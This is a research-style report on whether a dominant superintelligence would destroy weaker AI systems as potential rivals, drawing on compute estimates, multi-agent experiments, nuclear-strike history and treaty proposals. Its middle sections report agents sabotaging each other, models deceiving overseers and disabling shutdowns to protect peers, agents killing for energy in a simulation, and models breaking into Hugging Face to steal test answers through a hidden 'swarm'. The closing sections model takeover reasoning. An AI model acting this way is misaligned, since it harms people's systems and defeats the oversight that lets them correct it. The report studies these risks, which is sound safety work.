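Training a 24-billion-weight model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, one-seventieth as many as a frontier run of 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour to rent a data-centre processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the small model would cost about $2 million and the frontier run about $140 million. These figures cover only the final run, but leading companies use most of their computation for experiments. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

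Suppose a superintelligence deleted every copy of the small model but left the chips, the training text and the published methods. A builder with a cluster able to complete a 10^26-operation run in 100 days could train a replacement in about a day and a half, while someone with a single gaming card would need about 450 years. The deletion would hardly delay the builder with the cluster, who might be dangerous. It would stop the person with the gaming card, who has far too little hardware to train anything like a frontier model with current methods.

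Know-how would be harder to replace. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same ability. A builder with the least efficient methods could therefore need three months to do what would otherwise take a day and a half. But know-how also spreads without the weights. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's earlier protein-structure program, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Several laboratories also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with much less computation.

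Deleting every language model would set AI builders back further than deleting one small model, because they would also lose their coding assistants, the teacher models they use for distillation, and a quick way to produce training data. The delay might be many months for people who depend on AI to write their code. But they would still have their textbooks and processors, and people built the first language models without this help.

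In the decision model, destroying any one small model would therefore bring almost no benefit while clusters and methods remained. The benefit would be larger if the clusters were gone and only scattered gaming cards remained, because nobody could easily train a replacement.

### How much computation a superintelligence would need

All of this assumes that a rival would resemble current models and need a large cluster, but Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never become superintelligent and that a different, far more efficient method will produce superintelligence. He guesses that a machine with human-level ability and speed would need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. In his view, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known and developed. He thinks getting from the first impressive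 version to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of work or less.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its basic design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and the same design lets people learn farming, computing and rocketry without evolving separately for each. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, also has a fairly uniform structure, which suggests that one general learning method accounts for much of its ability. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

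The brain shows that a powerful learner can run without a data centre's electricity supply. It is much weaker evidence that a gaming card could do the same work, since nobody knows which of the brain's computations matter. Byrnes bases the one-card figure on opinions about what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the essay.

Critics reply that a weaker, less efficient version would almost certainly come first. It might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, so it would work first on large clusters, probably in combination with language models. Somebody with far more hardware would have built a system able to automate much of AI research long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. They add that evolution proceeds by small changes that are each useful on their own, which suggests that the brain's method has many parts that researchers would discover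 gradually. Byrnes answers that the parts may do nothing impressive until nearly all of them are in place.

Experience with language models supports the critics, since developers improved these models over years with ever larger training runs. But Byrnes's claim is about a different method, which trends in language models cannot rule out. Much of the disagreement is also about which system would arrive first, whereas this report assumes that a superintelligence already exists. Even if that system needed an enormous cluster, it might later discover how to build another on a single graphics card, and it would then have to consider whether anyone else could do the same.

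If Byrnes is right, ordinary hardware matters more than any existing model. Deleting every language model would leave a vast number of gaming cards, any of which might be able to run a rival. The superintelligence would have to destroy or guard the cards, or watch everyone capable of working out how to build one. Small models would matter mainly as research assistants. But if no people survived, an agent built from a small model might be the only researcher left, and deleting it could remove most of the danger.

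If large clusters remain necessary, small models are nearly harmless without them. An owner could fine-tune a laptop model, distil a better one into it and run it for longer on each problem, but it would still be well behind the best public models of 2026. A superintelligence could leave such models alone and guard the data centres and chip factories.

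## Experiments and incidents showing how AI agents treat other AI systems

Measurements of small models show what people could build from them, but not whether a more powerful AI would bother to interfere. Researchers can only observe AIs far weaker than a superintelligence, but they have put some of these in positions to sabotage, rescue, feed or kill other AI agents. In July 2026, a group of AI agents attacked another AI company's computers without anyone having planned it.

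### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The clearest case of AI agents turning on each other comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic ran the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each copy to rewrite the same Python server software, on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

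All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and turned to sabotage. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and planted malicious code, some of which copied itself or looked like another agent's work.

Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. The remaining runs never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

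In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one side won by locking out its competitors, but the agents later undid the lockout and made peace. These runs are the closest thing in the study to a dominant AI deciding what to do with defeated competitors, and the winner apparently gave up its advantage. But the winner was not dominant over everyone. In many of the successful truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in, whereas a superintelligence in control of the world would have nobody to ask. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force more quickly.

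In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents' truce included a tournament to see which language produced the best-performing program, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. Before one tournament, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral to the other agents but would probably favour Rust.

Anthropic suspects that the older models escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents wanted. The agents that made peace had recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. It is less clear why Mythos 5 was so much better at this. A LessWrong post about the study, also called *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, leaves open whether the cooperation emerged by itself or Anthropic deliberately trained for it.

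### Models that protect other models

A second group of experiments found almost the opposite behaviour. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether models would protect another model from shutdown without being asked. All eight models did so at least some of the time, and the rate reached 99% in some conditions.

In each scenario, the tested model either graded another model's work or managed files on a server that held the other model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown or deletion. No one told the tested model to prevent this, and it had information only about its past interactions with the other model. Potter and colleagues recorded models giving misleading information, interfering with the shutdown process, complying only when they expected to be monitored, and copying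 the other model's weights to another server.

The first version of the study, from spring 2026, covered seven models, and the ICML version added Claude Opus 4.5. Kahn (2026) reported some of the early results in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly acted openly, refusing to do the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

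The tested models still protected uncooperative peers, though less often. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, reports that the experiment represented these relationships with a summary of past collaboration, which gave each peer a trust score out of 10 (9.5 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one). The bad peer is the closest these experiments come to an unwelcome competitor, and the tested model could have got rid of it just by following its instructions. The models tended to save their peers even here, where a general tendency to eliminate other AI systems should have shown up.

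Some researchers doubt that the behaviour means much. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* reports criticism that the experiment's structure may explain the result, and that the models may have recognised they were in a simulation. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai said he would expect protective behaviour from models trained on human data, because people are protective by default. Potter replied to critics that "peer-preservation" named the outcome, and that the team had never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect each other.

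Google DeepMind had earlier found that models hardly ever schemed to preserve themselves once researchers removed language stressing the importance of the assigned goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley team, told Kahn that her prompts contained no such language. That answers one objection about the wording, but the scenarios still combined an imminent shutdown with a record of friendship or friction, which might lead a language model to continue a familiar story about loyalty.

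*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the tests with five of the models, using 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. The effects went in the same direction as in the original tests in most scenarios, but their size was less consistent. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while some of Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up.

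The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rates of protective behaviour did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. The behaviour therefore doesn't seem specific to other AIs. The models may avoid seriously harming whoever the task describes as a colleague.

Song warned in comments quoted by Axios that "the entire oversight architecture breaks" if a monitor won't report its peer's failures. A superintelligence that used models like these as guards would have the same problem. Anthropic's turf war also supports Salib's point that even exact copies of an AI can become competitors.

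### Competition for energy

Scarcity produced the most lethal behaviour, although only in a simulation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple agents compete for food. The language-model agents used energy with every step and died when it ran out. They could move, reproduce, give energy to others, or kill others and take their energy. The instructions described these options but did not tell the agents to survive.

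In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still used one unit per step and moving used two, so neither could last more than about 20 steps without the other's energy. Masumori and Ikegami ran the test with eight models, then repeated it with an added sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" version | Shared, "game" version |
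|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o killed its neighbour about as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku fed its neighbour. One of the attacking agents apologised to its neighbour before attacking. Both models had the same rules and the same amount of energy, so the difference must come from the models or from chance.

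Chance could explain much of the difference between these results. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixth, so each model probably had only six trials per version. Five attacks in six trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%, and no attacks in six trials are compatible with a true rate as high as 46%. Even GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one in the "game" version is not statistically significant by the usual standard, because a difference that large would appear about 8% of the time if the extra sentence had no effect.

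Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results offer little support for this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials, and in the original version Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All eight models date from May 2025 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about the agents of late 2026. Neither of two later survival simulations repeats the two-agent test with current models. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar world with food, trade and attacks, but its agents run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also old. *The Energy Society* (2026) makes the scarcity more realistic by giving each agent a limited number of tokens, so an agent stops operating if it writes too much.

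### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI (2026), two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a very large number of open-weight models for download. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

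OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and its later technical report calls their actions an unintended by-product of the attempt. The models targeted Hugging Face only because its computers held the test answers. A site full of downloadable models would be an obvious first target for an AI worried about future competitors. OpenAI's July statement describes the theft of test answers and the use of stolen credentials, but no attempt to damage the models stored there.

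Hugging Face's security staff and their own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. By the time OpenAI's team contacted them, they had also begun using open-source models to reconstruct what had happened. Models that anyone could download were therefore helping to defend against agents that included some of the most capable models in the world. An attacker that planned further ahead might have wanted to disable the defending models first, even if they would never become rivals, because they were useful to the people trying to stop it. An AI would have this reason to eliminate other systems mainly while it could still be defeated.

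*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, describes AI agents that set up a hidden message board, used attack methods other agents had shared, and began to call themselves a "swarm". Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were continuing. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to stop or report the others, though the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have sought each other out mainly when they were stuck, and the swarm kept to its narrow goal of getting the answers.

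OpenAI believes the agents cooperated partly because they were trained to assist a coordinating agent, which may have made them too ready to defer to others. If so, their cooperation is only weak evidence of solidarity.

### What triggered the hostility

In Anthropic's experiment, fights started when there was interference with a task. In the Sugarscape trials, they started because of a shortage of energy. In the peer-preservation tests, models protected a peer less often if they had a bad relationship with it, but they did not become hostile. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no quarrel with the company.

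Competition alone did not make the agents hostile to each other. Anthropic also placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game in which each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every means of direct communication, they still matched one another's prices through a public list. The agents were business rivals, but undercutting each other would have left all of them worse off.

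Training can make agents treat their competitors much worse. Anderson describes Claude models that lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Trying to make an agent harder to exploit may therefore also make it more aggressive, and developers could plausibly do this by accident when building a more powerful AI.

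In all these cases, the agents responded to what another system was doing, what it had done before or what it possessed. They were never prompted to predict that a harmless system would become dangerous later. If Anthropic had left a chess engine on the shared server, the agents competing there would probably have left it running, since it would not have blocked their work.

### An experiment on potential

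None of these studies varied the target's capability or its chance of becoming more capable. Anthropic used identical copies, and the Sugarscape pairs started with equal energy. Potter and colleagues varied the target's record of cooperation. *Peer preservation in LLMs* compared Qwen models of five sizes, from 2 billion to 397 billion weights, but only as the models making the decision. Smaller models generally protected their peers more often, though the trend was uneven.

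To test the argument about potential rivals, researchers would need a target that currently does no harm. They could ask an agent to run a company's computing cluster for several simulated months, with permission to remove unneeded software. The cluster would also contain one other AI system, such as a chess engine, a chatbot without tools, a small open-weight model or an idle agent. This system would use hardly any resources, and the agent would have no history with it.

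The experimenters would then vary one fact in the documents on the cluster. In one version, nobody plans to change the other system. In the others, it has a 1%, 10% or 50% chance of an upgrade that would let it compete for the cluster. The agent could delete, restrict or monitor the other system, leave it alone, or ask a human. The prompt shouldn't mention rivals or threats, because the aim is to find out whether the agent thinks of them without help.

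Deleting the system would have to use up a resource, such as several hours of computing time. If the agent weighs risks as the decision model assumes, it should start deleting once the chance of an upgrade reaches a certain level, its elimination threshold. Doubling the computing time that deletion uses should roughly double that threshold, and reliable monitoring should also raise it. An agent that deleted equally often regardless of what was in the documents might only be doing routine cleanup.

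The chess engine would be a useful check, since an agent that understood the engineering should doubt any document that predicted such an upgrade for a chess engine. Another version could replace the AI with an ordinary backup program equally likely to grow to fill the cluster. If the agent treated the two alike, it would be defending its resources and would have no particular concern about other AIs.

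Such an experiment would need many more runs than the Sugarscape test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deletions from 5% to 15%, researchers would need about 140 runs in each condition. Four systems and four forecasts make 16 conditions, or roughly 2,240 runs per model. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with several goals and different wording, since a result that depended on one prompt would be weak evidence about AI agents in general.

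### Why results from current agents transfer poorly

Even this experiment would test agents whose apparent desire to survive changes with the situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbour in half of the original Sugarscape trials, which looks like a strong desire to survive. But when Masumori and Ikegami told it to fetch treasure from behind a poison zone and warned that the poison would soon kill it, it complied every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave its energy away when starving, yet it complied with the treasure instruction in only a third of trials.

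Anderson similarly distinguishes agents that pursue the same misaligned goal in many contexts from agents that become misaligned in one context, such as a difficult test. The Hugging Face agents seem to belong to the second group. They were still dangerous, but they are a poor model of a superintelligence with long-term goals. That AI would have the same goals whether or not it was told it was playing a game, and how it treated a weak system would depend on how that system could affect those goals.

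The experiments are also very short. An agent with four hours to finish a programming job, much like the AI that cares only about this evening's calculation, has little reason to attack systems that might become rivals later. These studies found no preventive attacks, but we would expect that result even if the argument for eliminating potential rivals were correct.

A superintelligence would also understand other agents better. If Anthropic's explanation is right, many of the fights in its experiment began with a misunderstanding, and more capable systems might avoid such fights. But better understanding would remove only the mistaken reasons for hostility. A superintelligence that correctly predicted that someone would turn a model into a rival would still have a reason to be hostile to that model.

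Mythos 5 made its truces after Anthropic had trained it to behave well, whereas the scenario assumes that such training has failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model does not always put into words, so the model may have behaved better because it suspected a test. The turf-war results don't show how many truces the agents would have made if they had been certain that nobody was watching. A misaligned AI that expected people to judge it by how it treated weaker systems would have good reason to spare them until it no longer needed anyone's approval.

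## Where people have drawn the line against potential rivals

Governments and companies have often had to decide whether to stop something that was still harmless, a decision the agents in these experiments never faced. Several writers on AI have also proposed rules for stopping work on superintelligence before it succeeds. These decisions and proposals show what people target when they act early and what they leave alone.

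### Strikes on nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It counts an attack as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorised a strike that never happened, a government asked another country to help with one, or senior officials argued for one in private. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which also covers later years, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on countries that did not yet have the bomb.

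Most of these attacks came during wars that had already started. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway with commandos, bombers and saboteurs. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counted only two peacetime strikes: Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor and its 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor that was not yet running.

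A state was more likely to attack another, or seriously consider it, if the two had a history of violent conflict, the target's government was highly autocratic, or their foreign policies diverged. Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

All three predictors describe the programme's owner, not how close the programme was to a bomb. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and the two countries were on poor terms. Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because they had never fought a major war. Australia, Britain, France and India all considered or built the bomb, and nobody attacked them for it. A superintelligence that reasoned the same way would care more about who owned a laptop than about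 which model was on it.

It is less clear whether the likely consequences held attackers back. In Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical analysis, neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to deter states. Yet the United States decided against bombing Chinese nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994, partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. In 2007, President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor. He thought the air force could destroy it easily but expected a severe political reaction. These accounts may overstate the leaders' concern for world opinion, since such concern reflects well on them. Leaders may also weigh the consequences mainly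 when a threat seems moderate, and ignore them when they feel threatened enough.

Attackers also looked for bottlenecks. When Israel struck Iraq and Syria, each had one main facility and neither was about to build a weapon, so destroying a single site could cause a long delay. The 1991 campaign against Iraq was much larger but missed some facilities because the Americans didn't know they existed or where they were.

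In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage suggested. Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States, its facilities were scattered, some were probably secret, and it had the experts to rebuild whatever it lost. Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. The forecast was wrong, but the attack fit the theory behind it better, because the theory links attacks to past fighting, and Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024.

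The campaign damaged Iran's nuclear plants, but it did not end the attackers' worries, and it left inspectors knowing less than before about the uranium. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), 12 days of bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's uranium-enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have never seen. Iran has not let them return to any of the bombed sites either. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts the uranium stockpile at 441 kilograms. Associated Press' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026) reports that the agency's head said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran repairing the damaged facilities. But the United States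 had gone to war with Iran again in February 2026, and President Trump gave the nuclear programme as a major reason, despite having said that the first strikes "obliterated" it.

### Civilian reactors and expertise

A reactor that makes electricity or serves researchers can also help a country build a nuclear bomb, and countries have sometimes bombed such reactors. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor even though France had supplied it for peaceful purposes only and the IAEA had it under safeguards. Iraq bombed Iran's Bushehr power station while West Germany was helping to build it, though as part of a broader campaign against Iranian industry.

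These attacks are exceptions. Governments normally monitor a technology that could become dangerous but usually doesn't. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that civilian programmes seldom end in weapons, and most governments act as if they agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI that borrows heavily from nuclear arms control, notes that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. By comparison, a dozen or so attacks in 70 years is very few.

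However, this kind of guarding needs the owner's cooperation and the trust of worried neighbours. Israel bombed Osiraq despite the safeguards because it did not believe they would stop Saddam Hussein. In terms of the decision model, Israel expected the guards to miss far more than the IAEA expected. A superintelligence would not need anyone's permission to install cameras, and it would presumably know how good its own guards were.

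Bombing is much less effective against expertise. At the end of the Second World War, the Allies captured German nuclear scientists, and the United States hired German rocket engineers. In 1994, an international centre began finding peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists to give them less reason to sell their skills. Scher and colleagues cite all three efforts as precedents for managing AI researchers. A language model that has the expertise to train its own successor is somewhat like these scientists, but anyone with the model file can copy it.

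### Buying a competitor to close it

When a start-up is developing a product that might replace an established company's, the company can buy the start-up and drop the product. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer acquisitions*, looked for this practice in the pharmaceutical industry, where records show whether work on an experimental drug continues after its owner changes. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects and counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's business if it was for the same market and used the same biological mechanism as one of the buyer's own drugs.

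Most experimental drugs fail, so a single abandoned project doesn't show that the buyer meant to kill it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore compared acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's products with those that did not. The development rate was 23.4% lower for the overlapping projects. From this they estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of all pharmaceutical acquisitions, about 50 a year, are "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer deliberately shuts the project down. If about 23% of acquisitions involve an overlap, and deliberate shutdowns account for the whole gap, then 0.23 × 0.234 gives roughly the lower figure. On the same assumptions, more than three-quarters of the overlapping acquisitions were not killer acquisitions.

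The effect was concentrated in markets where the buyer faced little existing or potential competition. A company with ten competitors gains little by removing an eleventh, because the other ten will still hold its prices down, but a monopolist might lose most of its profits to a single newcomer. This is the most worrying finding for weak AI systems, since a dominant superintelligence would have a complete monopoly. It is more reassuring that buyers had no such motive to close projects that did not threaten their sales. A chess engine duplicates something a superintelligence can do, but takes nothing away from it.

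*Killer Acquisitions* found that such acquisitions were disproportionately common just below the thresholds for antitrust scrutiny. Regulators can't examine every deal, so they use a simple measure to decide which ones matter, and companies with something to hide can stay just under it.

A buyer might drop an overlapping drug for innocent reasons, such as thinking it wasteful to test two similar products or having wanted only the start-up's scientists. Cunningham and colleagues considered such explanations and concluded that sensible project selection does not explain the drop in development. *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, which evaluates their method, notes that antitrust regulators are scrutinizing such deals more in both pharmaceuticals and technology. The 5.3% to 7.4% estimate may not apply to software, where it is harder to tell whether two products compete and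 a buyer can easily merge one into another.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

People who want to stop anyone from building superintelligence have to say which of today's AI systems might lead to it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) places the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold matches experts at one task but can do little else. In Aguirre's view, a system with all three properties could replace people outright and would be very hard to control.

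Aguirre turns this into risk tiers. A system weak in all three properties faces no requirements. A system strong in one needs no permission for training, though it might need a safety case (a documented argument that it is safe) before release. If it is strong in two, the developer must register the training and submit to independent audits. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training begins. Developers of systems in this last tier would also be liable for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers were not negligent. Systems that were demonstrably weak, narrow or passive would qualify for ordinary liability.

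The definitions partly account for how easily a system could be made autonomous. A system counts as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" long tasks without much supervision, and as passive only if it would still be largely unable to act after modest modification. Engineers have turned chat models into agents so easily that few capable chatbots would now count as passive. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A narrow tool could also belong in a higher tier if it specialized in something dangerous enough, such as expert-level virology.

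Above these tiers, Aguirre would prohibit any model that uses more than 10^27 operations in training or runs at more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so this limit would not affect tools like it. But a distilled model's total includes the computation that went into its teacher, so a small model distilled from a prohibited one would also be prohibited, even if it ran on a laptop.

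Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Its advantage is that officials can count it. The EU's AI Act uses it more mildly, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but can argue that the model shouldn't be classified this way. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes such thresholds as an "initial filter", and finds that proposed treaties generally set them lower than existing law does.

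### A draft treaty that leaves old models running

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They would have preferred to regulate capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Because of this uncertainty, they propose that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

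The draft treaty restricts existing models much less. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using the many models above the training limit whose weights have already been released. They would instead ban further training of more than 10^23 operations on any such model. Existing commercial services could keep running in monitored data centres. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. The treaty's technical body could also let developers of self-driving vehicles or medical technology exceed the training limit under supervision.

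The table applies both proposals to the five leftover systems. The entries are inferences from the definitions, since neither proposal considers this set.

| System | Aguirre's test | MIRI's draft, for a copy that already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Strong in one property | Keeps running |
| Protein-structure program | Strong in one property | Keeps running, and further research is welcome |
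| Chatbot without tools | Strong in two, or three if easily made autonomous | Keeps running under monitoring, with limits on further training |
| Small open-weight model | Strong in one or two, depending on its ability | Keeps running, with limits on further training |
| Near-frontier agent | Strong in all three | Keeps running under monitoring, unless it can speed up AI research |

The exception for the agent matters. Scher and colleagues designed their limits around training because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to contribute much to superintelligence just by running. They warn that if a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, agents matched expert training recipes, which suggests that AI is now close to or already past that level of ability.

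The draft treaty would let people keep a small model with 24 billion weights but not train another like it, because training one on 10 trillion tokens would exceed the limit. It would hardly interfere with improving such a model, since distilling a strong model into a laptop-sized one takes less than a tenth of the computation at which monitoring starts. Better training methods let people do more within any fixed limit each year, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

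The limits partly reflect what inspectors can find. The draft would require owners to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues say they chose this number partly because smaller clusters would be harder to locate. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the search for hidden computers is the first part to fail as the limits get lower. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only specialised AI processors, not gaming cards.

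The leniency is partly a matter of convenience. Destroying the world's AI processors would give governments far more warning, since anyone who broke the treaty might need a decade to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they thought monitoring was feasible and destroying the processors would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI.

### Sabotage between states

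Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to attack each other's AI projects without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a state racing to build superintelligence can dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the AI, and puts everyone at risk if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

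One example of an escalation ladder starts with spying on developers. Next comes covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making processors fail more often. Training is unpredictable enough that the victims might blame bad luck. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, then physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A large data centre above ground is an easy target, and building one underground could take three to five times as long.

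In the strategy Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the targets are "destabilizing" projects, meaning serious attempts to build an AI powerful enough to overturn the balance of power between states. They want inspections to help governments avoid attacking data centres that only run consumer services. Another part of the strategy covers weaker models and aims to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. People have reason to worry about a small model that can provide detailed information about viruses, because terrorists could use it, but that doesn't make the model a rival.

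A government could still misjudge which projects are destabilizing, because the same processors can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the problems with no neat technical solution. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, so neither side would have to reveal its secrets.

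### How far the comparison goes

These rules are crude largely because the people applying them lack information. Israel could not know what Saddam Hussein intended, antitrust officials can't study every merger, and nobody can tell from a training plan exactly what a model will be able to do. A dominant superintelligence would probably understand the models and their owners much better, so it could be more selective. It might ignore an enormous model that only forecasts the weather, even if the model's training exceeded every limit above. It might also destroy a small program that no treaty would cover, if it recognised in it an early form of the far more efficient method that Byrnes expects.

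The superintelligence would also have less to restrain it. It would not need to buy its competitors or face a regulator, and by assumption none of the remaining systems could retaliate effectively. How much this matters depends on why people held back. Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics suggest that the prospect of retaliation and condemnation did little to deter strikes, but the decisions over China, North Korea and Syria suggest that it sometimes mattered a great deal. The cluster of drug company acquisitions just below the antitrust thresholds also looks as if the companies would make more such deals if nobody were checking. On balance, a superintelligence without these constraints would probably act against some systems that a government in its position would tolerate.

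A dominant superintelligence would mostly see AI systems as threats worth eliminating if they had a real chance of becoming rivals. Bombing X-ray machines would be a pointless way to prevent nuclear proliferation, so governments wouldn't do it even if they had no retaliation to fear. Destroying a chess engine would be just as pointless for a superintelligence that had nothing to fear.

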